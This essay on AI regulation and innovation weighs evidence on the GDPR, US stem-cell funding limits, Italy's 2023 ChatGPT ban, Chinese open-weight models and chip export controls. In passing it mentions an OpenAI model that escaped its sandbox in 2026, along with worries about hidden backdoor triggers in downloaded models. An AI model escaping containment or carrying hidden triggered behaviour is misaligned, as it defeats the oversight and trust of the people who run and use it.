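Some economists argue that regulation can make firms more inventive. The best-known version of this argument is the Porter hypothesis, which Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde set out in 1995 for environmental rules. It holds that a well-designed rule prompts firms to find better methods, and that the savings offset some or all of the cost of compliance. Tomić and Dragičević report some support in the literature for the weak form, that regulation induces innovation. Carbon pricing, for instance, redirected patenting from combustion engines to cleaner technologies. Whether firms benefit overall remains contested.

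Supporters of AI regulation sometimes stretch this evidence. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) writes that investment flows towards regulated markets and that environmental standards created the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. The GDPR studies found the opposite about investment, at least in the short run, and subsidies and cheaper batteries may also have helped the carmakers. Abiri adds that companies say well-designed governance frameworks streamline their development. Such reports deserve the same caution as the survey in which small developers said they had lost features because of rules.

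The better evidence supports a narrower claim, that rules often change what firms work on and that total innovation may rise or fall as a result. An AI rule that moved researchers from capability to safety would look like a loss to anyone who measured only capability.

### From apps to frontier developers

The firms in these studies are very different from the few companies that build frontier AI. The GDPR's effects on investment were strongest for new ventures, and the French data leave out the country's largest firms. Much of the cost of complying with such rules is fixed, so a data protection officer or a legal opinion takes up a large part of a two-person app company's budget but almost none of a frontier developer's. If an AI law mainly requires documents and audits, the GDPR results probably overstate how much it would slow the largest developers.

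Deal counts are also a poor measure of investment at the frontier. According to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), very large deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide. Europe could lose a quarter of its deals with little effect on total investment if they were small, while the loss of one very large deal could reduce the total substantially. Counts of patents and app launches have the same problem, because they give a minor product as much weight as a major one.

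Unlike the GDPR, Amodei's proposed waiting period would restrict the work itself, so a company could not shorten a 60-day wait by hiring more lawyers. The forecasts of a delay of several months are based on the wait alone and do not include compliance costs. Critics can therefore argue that such a rule would slow the companies it binds without citing the GDPR, and supporters cannot rebut them by pointing to weak effects from a disclosure law.

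The lesson about entry may carry over better. When nobody can predict which newcomers will succeed, a rule that discourages newcomers also discourages some future leaders. Amodei's outline exempts companies below the frontier, which spares most newcomers the direct burden but creates a threshold. The French results suggest that some companies would stop just short of it. How many would do so depends on how much they could gain by crossing it. A firm with 49 employees usually earns little extra profit from hiring one more, so even a modest burden can deter it. An AI company that could reach the frontier stands to gain far more, so a wait of two or three months is less likely to deter it.

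## Do restrictions spread AI to places and people beyond the rules?

A rule can slow every firm it binds and still fail if the work continues somewhere else. Some critics go further and say that restrictions make matters worse, because AI ends up with people who take less care. This could happen if firms or researchers relocate, users get around a ban or switch to models from elsewhere, or developers hide their work from the authorities.

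For any of these routes, a critic has to show that the activity moved, that it would not have moved there anyway, and that the people now doing it are less careful than those who did it before.

| Route | It moved | It would not have gone there anyway | The new hands are less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation | Projects stop in the regulated place and resume elsewhere | Similar work that the rule did not touch stayed put | Safety practice is weaker at the destination |
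| Getting round a ban | Blocked users reach the product again | Evasion did not rise as much in similar countries without a ban | Evaders use the product with fewer safeguards than before |
| Switching models | Users drop the restricted models and adopt others | The other models were not already gaining at that pace | The new models have weaker safeguards |
| Going underground | Hidden projects start or grow after the rule | Developers did not already work in secret | Hidden projects do less testing than open ones did |

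Evidence of a leak is not yet evidence of harm. Suppose 100 people use a model and each creates 1 unit of risk. A ban stops some of them, and the rest move to an alternative that creates 2 units each. If 30 people move, total risk falls from 100 to 60. If 70 move, it rises to 140. The ban raises total risk only if

share of users who move > risk per user before ÷ risk per user after,

which in this example is one half. If the alternative is no more dangerous than the original, the share would have to exceed 100%, so the ban could not raise the risk just by moving existing users, however badly it leaked. It might still be a bad rule, since a ban that stops few people may not be worth what it costs everyone else, but that is a different complaint.

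### Stem-cell research after 2001

Economists have studied relocation closely in another field, human embryonic stem cell research. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated these cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body, in 1998. Research on them involves destroying embryos, and in August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to work on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could not use federal grants to create or study new lines, but states and private donors could still fund any of this research. The policy lasted until March 2009.

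Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, took 16 early articles on human embryonic stem cells and counted the later papers that cited them, separately for authors in the United States and elsewhere. They did the same for early articles on RNA interference, a technique for silencing genes. American laboratories had pioneered both fields in the same year, but no comparable policy touched RNA interference. If the American position weakened in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy is the likely reason. A simple count of American stem cell papers before and after 2001 would reveal little about the policy's effect, because the field was new and growing fast.

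They did not use other kinds of stem-cell research as the main comparison. Scientists who could not get money for embryonic cells might have turned to adult or animal cells, and the policy itself would then have enlarged the comparison group. Few laboratories could switch to RNA interference, which needs different methods and materials.

American output was 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American research recovered between 2004 and 2007. Scientists at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, and the shortfall was smaller for papers written with foreign colleagues than for purely American ones. Harvard, for example, began raising private money soon after the announcement. A scientist who used private money for new cell lines and federal money for old ones had to keep two physically separate laboratories, which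 a rich university can afford more easily than a poor one.

The decline began in 2001, although the policy came only in August of that year and research of this kind takes six months to a year to reach print. Furman and colleagues attribute the early part of the decline to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when scientists did not know what the new administration would fund. They reasonably treat that uncertainty as part of the same shock, but this means the written policy did not cause the whole shortfall.

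In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Vakili, McGahan and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about American science. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and compared their authors' locations with those of authors in two other fields. They sorted foreign countries into those that permitted the research and those that constrained it.

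| Where the authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries that permitted the research | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries that constrained it | 11% | 28% | 25% |

Over the whole decade, the United States produced at least as large a share of embryonic stem-cell papers as of papers in the other two fields, and Vakili and colleagues found no significant effect on the American total. These results are compatible with a shortfall of 35% to 40% that lasted a few years, because averaging over the decade obscures the early dip. Vakili and colleagues also saw the United States lag early on and then catch up.

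Research did move within the United States, though, and became concentrated in states that paid for it. In about 2007, publications in the five states that had begun funding in 2005 or 2006 began to outpace those in states without funding, and California alone accounted for 30% of the American papers. Some of that work would have gone to California and Massachusetts anyway, since they were already strong in biology. American scientists working on embryonic stem cells also collaborated with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the comparison fields.

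The bottom row of the table is the clearest sign that restrictions move research. Germany, France, Italy, Japan and the other constrained countries produced about a quarter of the papers in the comparison fields but only 11% of those on embryonic stem cells. Law may not be the whole reason. Vakili and colleagues classified countries as constrained based partly on their cultural norms, and scientists in a country that disapproves of embryo research might avoid it even without a legal restriction.

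Some of the foreign growth may also have been a response to the American policy. In interviews that Vakili and colleagues cite, people in China, India and Brazil described American reluctance as a reason to invest in the field. If so, the shortfall of 35% to 40% overstates what American science lost, because it is measured against other countries. It would also mean that a restriction in one country led others to do more, as critics of AI rules fear.

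Neither group examined whether laboratories in the permissive countries were less careful. "Permissive" describes their embryo laws, and the list includes Britain, Canada and Sweden. Where the research went hardly mattered to someone who objected to destroying any embryo, so every displaced experiment counted against the policy. Someone worried about AI safety would also need to know how careful the new laboratories are.

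The American stem-cell policy withheld funding but did not ban research. Frontier AI companies raise their money privately, so a rule that slowed them would have to restrict the work itself, as the constrained countries did. The stem-cell scientists with the most resources were the first to find a way around the restrictions. If AI follows the same pattern, the frontier companies that Amodei's law would bind are the ones best able to move work abroad, though they also have the most to leave behind. Predictions that developers would leave California over its AI rules need the same kind of evidence, including a comparison with developers elsewhere, since they sometimes move too.

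### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The authority lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. The ban was an early enforcement of the GDPR against a chatbot. Because its purpose was privacy, it is weak evidence of how a safety rule for developers would work. But it was sudden and covered only one EU country, which made it a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for one group but not for similar groups.

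Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) released their results in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* while the ban was still in force. They compared Italian, Austrian and French users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in a sample of more than 8,000. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered.

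The 50% drop applies only to releases, which are packaged versions of a program that other people can install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4% published a release on a given day, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. Roughly 960 of the Italian users listed an organisation, so about 23 of them would publish a release on an ordinary day, and the ban reduced that number by about 12. The total activity of these users did not fall. Users who listed no organisation showed no systematic change on any measure.

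A year later the same economists replaced that paper with a larger one, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. It expanded the sample to 36,374 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and changed the main measure to whether a user produced anything that day, such as new code or a fix for a reported problem. It also split users by experience, counting anyone who had opened an account in 2017 or later as less experienced. In the first two business days of the ban, less experienced Italians were about 10% more likely to produce something than they would have been without it. Experienced users showed no systematic change in overall output, though they closed fewer reported problems over four days.

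The same two economists, studying the same ban, first reported a sharp fall and then a modest gain. Most of the difference comes from what and whom they counted. Releases are rare enough that a dozen people can halve them, while the broader measure covers activities that nearly a quarter of users do on any given day. The first paper also tested four measures on two groups of users in those two days, and only one of the eight results stood out, which makes a fluke more likely. When Kreitmeir and Raschky reran the release measure on the larger sample, they found a fall of about 0.17 percentage points, which could easily be chance. They describe this as confirming the earlier result. The direction is the same, but the fall is about a seventh of the size, though it was measured among all users and not only those with an organisation.

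The later finding also needs careful interpretation. These are the changes in the share of less experienced users who produced something, calculated from the later paper's estimates.

| Period compared | Italy | Austria, France and Spain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days before and two after | +0.5 points | −1.9 points | +2.4 points |
| Four days before and four after | −0.4 points | −2.2 points | +1.8 points |

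Italian users' activity barely changed after the ban. The estimated gain comes mainly from a slowdown among users in the other countries, and the method assumes that Italians would have slowed down equally without the ban. The days after the ban fell in the week before Easter. If people in Spain or France take more of that week off than Italians do, some of the estimated gain is due to holidays rather than the ban.

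Kreitmeir and Raschky checked for this kind of problem in two ways. They found that Italy and the other countries had not been diverging in the days before the ban, and that the ban had no effect on two activities ChatGPT doesn't help with, such as making a project public. These checks are of limited use for ruling out an Easter effect, because the first covers only four days in March, before Holy Week, and the two activities in the second are very rare. When the economists compared people working on the same project, the gain for less experienced users was too small to distinguish from zero, although they think the overall pattern held up.

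They attribute the gain to beginners no longer losing time to faulty code from ChatGPT. That is plausible, but they had no data on who used ChatGPT before the ban or stopped during it. The only safe conclusion about productivity is that the effects were small and brief. A critic who still cites the 50% figure is relying on a result that the researchers themselves have since replaced.

The evidence on evasion is somewhat better. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a synthetic control built from other EU countries. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about tools for getting round internet blocks were 52 points higher than expected, on an index from 0 to 100, and they averaged about 21 points higher over the week. Use of one such tool rose by about 9% in one form and hardly at all in another. Many people evidently looked for a way round the ban, but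 it is less clear how many found one, because the data don't include whether anyone who used these tools then opened ChatGPT.

Even if many Italians got around the ban, they were the same people using the same product, with whatever safeguards OpenAI had built into it. Evasion could have undone the ban, including its intended privacy protection, but it would not have shifted use to a less careful provider. For that to happen, Italians would have had to switch to chatbots with weaker safeguards, which neither paper measured.

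Investors seem to have expected more serious damage than the GitHub data show. Jeremy Bertomeu and three colleagues studied Italian share prices during the ban. According to a summary of their working paper by WashU, where Bertomeu teaches, shares in Italian firms in the industries most exposed to the technology returned 8.7% less than similar European stocks. Small and newly founded Italian firms did about 7% worse than larger, established ones.

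A month without a chatbot cannot have directly destroyed that much value. If a firm is worth 15 years of profits, losing all profit for a month would reduce its value by about 0.6%. So either investors expected the ban to last or lead to more bans, or something unrelated hit these shares in April. The 8.7% is better read as a measure of alarm than of lost production, and it does not show whether AI use moved elsewhere.

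### Would limits on open models hand users to China?

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. A government might want to restrict these open-weight releases because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. A common objection is that users would turn to Chinese models if American companies could not release open ones.

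Users have already turned to Chinese open language models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models, mostly on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. One of its measures is the share of new adaptations, meaning versions other people make by training an existing model further.

| Measure | Chinese share earlier | Chinese share later |
|---|---|---|
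| New adaptations | 10% (November 2023) | 70% (February 2026) |
| Cumulative downloads | 29% (March 2025) | 56% (March 2026) |
| Text processed through OpenRouter, a service that runs models for users | 3% (late 2024) | 73% (January 2026) |

Most of the growth in adaptations came from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Its share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

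Automated software inflates download counts, especially for small models, and a company that downloads a model once and runs it for millions of customers counts as a single download. The OpenRouter figures cover only the ten most used open models each month. But the measures have different flaws and show the same direction.

The Chinese share of new adaptations rose from 10% to 70% by 2026 without a US ban on open releases. If Congress had passed a ban in late 2023, the share would have reached at least 70%, and critics who had objected that the ban would hand the market to China would have seemed right. But the ban could have caused only the part of the increase above 70%.

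Lambert and Brand don't isolate the causes of the shift, but their account suggests some. In December 2024, the best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones on a ranking in which people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. A small lead in quality can produce a large lead in use, because most people pick whichever model is best. Alibaba also releases models in many sizes, including small ones that are cheap to run. Meta, whose Llama models had led the field, lost ground after it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The threat of regulation may also have made American companies cautious, but they don't seem to have retreated generally, since OpenAI entered the field with open models of its own in 2025.

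A ban considered now has less room to cause harm than the headline suggests, because most new adaptations already use Chinese models. Of every 100 made in February 2026, about 70 used Chinese models, about 26 used American ones and 4 used European ones. If people stopped making the 26 based on American models and didn't replace them, the Chinese share would rise to 70 out of 74, or 95%, even though no one else had adopted a Chinese model. To show displacement, a critic would need to know how many people switched, which can't be worked out from the Chinese share alone.

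The 26 would not disappear at once either, because a ban on new releases would leave the old models in circulation, and people would gradually stop using them as they aged. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models each still accounted for about a tenth of new adaptations, even though Meta had released little for a year.

Some of the evidence favours the critics. Large open models from OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia gathered roughly 17 to 20 times as many downloads as the tenth most popular model of similar size had at the same age, so people clearly want good American open models. If a ban stopped new ones, some of those people would choose Chinese models, while others would pay for closed American ones, stay with old versions or give up. Estimating the size of the ban's effect requires estimating how many people would do each.

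Restrictions set by American companies, rather than by regulators, may also push work toward Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* says that American developers prohibit others from training competing models on their outputs, whereas a Western company may legally learn from a Chinese open model. For example, the American laboratory Thinking Machines at first trained its Inkling model independently, but in a later stage used data generated by Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Sequoia, a venture capital firm with a financial interest in AI companies, wants American developers to sell access to their outputs for such training. The example shows a plausible way for a restriction to send work to Chinese models, but it cannot show that the laboratory would have used an American model if it could.

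It is harder to establish whether this would give less careful people access to AI. A person who swaps one downloadable model for another of equal ability gains no new capability. Proliferation would require the Chinese model to be more capable than the American one it replaced, or to have weaker safeguards, and adoption figures measure neither. Sequoia Capital raises a different worry, that a model might have hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, and that users can't rule this out even if they have the weights. It says it is not accusing any Chinese company of this.

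If equally capable Chinese models stay available, the more likely failure of an American ban is that it would achieve little. People could still download dangerous capabilities, and the result would be roughly the same as without the ban, except that the United States would lose some influence over the software that others build on. Supporters of a ban must therefore also compare it with what would happen without it, and they cannot claim the benefit of removing capabilities that anyone can still get from China.

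Chinese models could also become harder to get abroad. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting overseas access to advanced models, though they have announced no final policy. If China stopped publishing its best models, users could keep the versions they had but would get no better ones. An American ban would then send fewer people to new Chinese models and do more to limit what anyone could download.

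### Would development go underground?

Critics sometimes argue that strict rules would drive AI development into secrecy. This is the hardest of the four claims to test, because a project that succeeds in hiding leaves little to count. Economists studying limits on stem cell funding could find the research through citations, because scientists who lost federal money still published their results. That method would not work on hidden AI projects. Even for stem cells, Furman and colleagues could not get precise figures for the private money that replaced federal grants, though spending it was legal.

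Restrictions are more likely to drive some kinds of AI development into hiding than others. Training a frontier model takes many chips and a lot of electricity, both of which are hard to hide. Adapting a downloaded model takes far less of both. A licensing rule for frontier training might therefore push few large projects into hiding, while a ban on modifying open models could push many small ones there. The small projects would matter for safety only if they produced something more dangerous than what was already available.

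Direct evidence of an undeclared project could come from inspectors, employees or leaked records. Indirect evidence might be a data centre that uses much more power than its declared work requires, or a capable model with no known developer. Chips smuggled past export controls would show that hardware can move unseen, but not that anyone had trained a model on it.

Discovering a secret AI project would not show that a rule caused the secrecy. AI companies already work on models that the public has never seen, and OpenAI had not released the model that escaped its sandbox in 2026. To blame a rule, a critic would need evidence that secrecy increased after the rule took effect, and increased less where the rule did not apply. Internal messages showing that a company decided to hide a project because of the rule would be stronger evidence. Reporting requirements complicate the comparison because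 they uncover projects that were already hidden, which can make secrecy seem to grow.

If nobody finds a hidden project, how reassuring that is depends on how hard they looked. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a ban would produce a large secret project, and that inspectors would find such a project within a year 60% of the time. After a year in which they find nothing, the chance that one exists falls to

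(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%.

If inspectors would find a breach only 10% of the time, a year without a detection lowers the chance of one just to 28%, so it is almost no evidence. Critics cannot treat the lack of evidence as a sign that developers hide breaches well, and it is proof of compliance for supporters only if someone was in a position to notice a breach.

Hiding an AI project could make its developers less careful or more careful. Nobody audits them and they cannot easily ask outsiders for help, but they also have strong reasons to stop the model from leaking or causing an incident that would attract attention. Comparing the project's testing before and after it went into hiding would show which effect was stronger, and that comparison would probably have to come from someone who had worked there.

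A company could break Amodei's waiting period in a publicly known data centre, by using its new model for research on the next one before the wait was over. The outline's embedded evaluators might catch this if they could see which models the company's researchers were using and for what. Their records from before and after the law took effect would also provide the first real data on whether such a rule leads companies to hide their research.

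## Have chip export controls sped up Chinese technology?

The United States has restricted sales of sensitive technology to China for decades, and critics say the restrictions backfire because Chinese firms learn to make what they can no longer buy. Economists have studied this claim more closely than similar claims about other technology restrictions.

Today the argument is mostly about Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI chips, and its Chinese competitor Huawei. Critics say that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against tighter controls, and reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeated it when members of Congress questioned him on 1 December 2026.

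Critics may mean that China will have better chips sooner than it would have without the controls, which is a claim of absolute acceleration. Most of the research instead measures other effects, usually whether Chinese firms spend more on research or file more patents.

### The controls from 2007 to December 2026

In June 2007 the US Department of Commerce began requiring exporters to get a licence for certain goods with both civilian and military uses if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were going to military users in China. Many exporters could not tell which Chinese firms had military ties, so they avoided risky sales.

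The department also keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American technology. Officials refuse licences by default for most Chinese firms on it. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, counted no more than 25 Chinese additions in any year before 2018, and 308 in 2024.

The United States introduced controls aimed specifically at AI in October 2022, restricting sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. It has expanded these controls since, though not steadily. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme called the AI Diffusion Rule, but that May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

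The largest loosening concerned Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind the company's best. In December 2025 President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Under conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity that went to American customers, and a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first.

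Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the US approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Few of them arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that by May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200, but none had received any. By then the obstacle was the Chinese government, which admitted the chips only under its own case-by-case import licences, James reported in August in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia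 announced that month that it had stopped shipping H200s, but did not explain why.

The United States then tightened its export controls again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule in force since 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also adds licence requirements for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

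Congress may go further. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. The bills would block sales to China of chips from the generation after the H200 for at least 18 months, require a way to track exported chips, and tighten limits on chipmaking machines. None of the three was law at that point, but the defence bill has passed every year for half a century.

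Washington and Beijing both now restrict sales of American chips to China, so it is easy to overstate the effect of a further American ban. Suppose that Washington banned the H200 outright, and that Beijing would otherwise have let in 100,000 of them a year. The ban would deprive Chinese developers of only those 100,000 chips a year, even if Washington had approved more, and much of Huawei's protection from American competition would come from Beijing's limit. Critics can reply that Beijing wants to depend less on American chips because Washington cut it off before. If so, the controls as a whole may have had a large effect even though one more ban would have a small one.

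Chinese companies have also gained access to advanced chips despite the controls. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips while Chinese companies rented computing power from data centres there. This appeared to be legal under US enforcement at the time, although the Commerce Department now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited it. Smugglers took other chips into China, though nobody has published a reliable total. Huang conceded under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there, but maintained that the company had obeyed the law.

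Because of these leaks, Chinese AI developers lost access to fewer chips than the rules suggest and had less reason to buy from Huawei. This weakens the arguments both for and against the controls.

### Importers and their suppliers after 2007

The strongest evidence that export controls can spur innovation comes from the 2007 rule. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, used the way officials chose which products it would cover. A draft in July 2006 listed 77 product groups. After public comments, officials reviewed each product's military use, how much of it the United States exported, and whether China could buy it elsewhere. They dropped 18 groups and kept 59.

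The economists compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported some of the 18 dropped products and none of the controlled ones. Both kinds of firm bought specialised foreign goods that American officials had considered restricting, so they should resemble each other more than two importers picked at random. The data run from 2000 to 2013. In simplified form, the calculation is

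outcome = β × (imported controlled goods before 2007) × (year is 2007 or later) + firm's usual level + county's level that year + other controls

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. β is therefore a difference-in-differences estimate of the extra change among importers of controlled goods once the rule applied. The county term removes the effect of anything that affected all firms in a county in the same year, such as a local subsidy. The other controls account for the fact that firms already growing fast or patenting heavily may have been on a different trend.

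The rule clearly reduced trade. Relative to the comparison firms, the affected importers bought 89.5% less of the controlled goods, by value, from the United States. Their purchases of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so suppliers in other countries did not fully make up the loss.

They also innovated more. Spending on research and development rose by 49.1%, patent applications by 41.3% and the number of inventors named on them by 30.4%. Patenting showed no sign of rising before the rule, but it rose soon afterward and stayed higher for at least six years. Private firms accounted for most of the increase. The number of patents eventually granted rose too, which suggests that the firms were not simply copying foreign products, since Chinese law does not allow patents on technology that is already public.

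The direction of the effects is more certain than their exact size. The estimated increases were 65.1% for patents related to the controlled products, 41.6% for all other patents, and 41.3% for total patents, but a total cannot grow by less than both of its parts. The discrepancy probably arises because the economists estimated each figure separately, on a scale that compresses large counts. When they matched each affected importer with a very similar firm, the increase in research spending was no longer distinguishable from zero, though the increase in patents remained. Another test on a much smaller sample gave estimates of similar size, but many of them could have been due to chance.

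Officials also didn't drop the 18 product groups at random. If they tended to drop goods that many countries sold, those goods may have been more mature, and patenting by the firms that used them might have grown more slowly anyway. The absence of a gap before 2007 makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The Chinese government may also have directed subsidies at the technologies the US government considered most sensitive, and the county term would not remove the effect of those subsidies.

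Patents related to controlled products rose by 361% among Chinese firms that supplied those products to the affected importers. These suppliers had filed very few such patents before, so the increase was only about 0.07 a year per supplier. For every 100 suppliers, that is a rise from roughly 2 related patents a year to roughly 9. The suppliers' other patents did not increase significantly.

Liu and colleagues identified these suppliers from tax invoices that begin only in 2014. A firm that learned to make a controlled product after 2007, patented it and then won customers would count as a supplier throughout the study, while a firm that tried and failed would be missing. The quadrupling may therefore be partly a result of selecting firms that succeeded.

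Liu and colleagues mention that France adopted mechanised cotton spinning faster when a blockade during the Napoleonic Wars kept British goods out, and that China's cuts to rare earth exports in 2010 spurred innovation in other countries. Such cases make it plausible that a restriction can create an industry in the countries it targets. How quickly it does so depends on how hard the missing product is to make. Only the Dutch company ASML has managed to produce the lithography machines needed to print the circuits of the most advanced chips onto silicon.

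### The Entity List and its conflicting results

Studies of the Entity List have reached conflicting results. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that listing reduced innovation. It compared firms listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted Chinese firms in the same sectors and with similar patent histories. Patent applications by the listed firms fell by 9.9% relative to the others, or by 14.0% when patents that later inventors cited more often counted for more.

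The whole decline came from firms that had worked with US inventors. After listing, these firms collaborated with Americans less and patented less. Firms without such partners did not patent less, and may have patented more. This could explain much of the difference from the 2007 results. The 2007 rule restricted access to goods, which firms can try to replace by inventing their own, whereas listing also cut some firms off from collaborators who had helped them invent.

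Cao and colleagues also found effects beyond the listed firms. Chinese firms in fields that build on the sanctioned technologies patented less, while firms in fields that supply ideas to them patented modestly more. The second effect is in the same direction as the surge among suppliers after 2007.

Firms can file fewer patents without inventing less. A firm that expects to lose foreign customers has less reason to protect its inventions abroad, and a firm under American scrutiny might prefer to keep discoveries secret or patent them through an affiliate. These motives are somewhat less able to explain the fall in citation-weighted patents, but only if firms kept filing their best inventions openly.

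Other economists have found the opposite for the same list. In *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a draft marked as very preliminary, Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) report that listed firms increased both research spending and patenting, as did their Chinese suppliers and unlisted Chinese firms that imported the same products. Albertson and colleagues cite four more papers in which listing increased patents, research spending or other measures of innovation.

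Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, measured the finances of listed firms from 2012 to 2024. Listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, and most of the effects persisted. It had no significant effect on solvency, a firm's ability to cover its debts, so they conclude that listing shrinks firms but does not usually put them out of business.

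That last conclusion depends partly on how the researchers chose their sample. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list had enough data. A firm needed at least three years of accounts after its listing to qualify, so any that collapsed within a year or two were excluded. The losses may also look larger than they were, because the researchers could not see whether listed firms moved business to new affiliates. Suppose a listed firm's revenue falls from 100 to 42 and an unlisted affiliate takes over sales of 40. The listed firm's revenue has fallen by 58%, but the group's has fallen by only 18%.

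### Why good studies can disagree

Some of these results are compatible. A firm can invent more while losing customers, as the importers did after 2007, when their sales fell by 3.4% relative to the comparison firms. Revenue measures how much a restriction hurts a firm now, and patents are better evidence of how it is trying to recover, but neither shows whether it will succeed.

The findings on the 2007 rule may also not apply to AI chips, because the data end nine years before the United States restricted them. Chinese firms were then further from the technological frontier and could make progress by working out how to make products that already existed elsewhere. A leading Chinese chipmaker in the 2020s has fewer such products to learn from, although it also has more engineers and money.

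The findings on the Entity List are harder to reconcile, because the studies look at the same rule and often the same outcome. American officials list firms they consider strategically important. These firms had filed far more patents than other Chinese firms before they were listed, and many would have kept growing quickly anyway, so comparing them with ordinary firms may overstate how much the list increased their growth. Cao and colleagues reduced this problem by matching firms on their past patents, but if officials choose firms for what they are about to do, they are using information that past patents don't show.

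Chinese government subsidies cause a related difficulty, because the patents they fund are an effect of the listing only if the listing prompted the subsidies. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that included chips, in 2015, so much of the support was already coming before the list grew quickly. Researchers would need to know when and why officials decided on each subsidy.

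The comparison firms may also react to a restriction. Suppose it leads the targeted firms to file 10 more patents than they otherwise would, and the comparison group is the same size.

| How comparison firms react | Effect on restricted firms | Effect on comparison firms | Study's estimate | National total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They carry on as before | +10 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| They fear they will be next and invent more | +10 | +20 | −10 | +30 |
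| They lose engineers to the restricted firms | +10 | −10 | +20 | 0 |

The restricted firms respond identically in every row, but the study's estimate ranges from −10 to +20. In the middle row, the estimate suggests that the restriction suppressed innovation, even though the country as a whole invented more. The estimate is highest in the bottom row, where there is no national gain.

The evidence conflicts on the direction of this bias. Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that unlisted importers of the same products invented more, as in the middle row, which would make a negative estimate overstate the harm to Chinese innovation. But Cao and colleagues found a modest fall in patents among unlisted firms in the same fields as listed ones. If their comparison firms suffered in the same way, listing did more damage than their 9.9% estimate.

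### From firm-level gains to a national effect

The table also shows why adding up the gains after 2007 wouldn't measure how much faster China progressed. The 41.3% increase in patents is relative to importers of the dropped products, so it leaves out anything that happened to both groups.

Even a real national increase in patents might not mean faster progress. If 50 firms each spend a year learning to make a component they used to buy, they may file hundreds of patents and still have only the same component. The critics' best argument is that the skills these firms gain could prove useful later. But the firms have given up whatever their engineers would otherwise have worked on. Liu and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the extra innovation led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity.

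Frontier technology also depends on a few firms. The 2007 study gives a typical importer the same weight as the firm that might build China's best chip, so the average gain could be large even if the firms that matter most for AI were delayed. Those firms could also have gained more than the average. The firm-level studies support a narrower version of the critics' claim, that some Chinese firms invest and invent more when they lose access to American goods, but they do not show that China's most advanced chips have arrived sooner.

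### What the controls cost American suppliers

Critics often add that lost sales leave American firms with less money for research. If that slowed American progress, China could catch up without speeding up.

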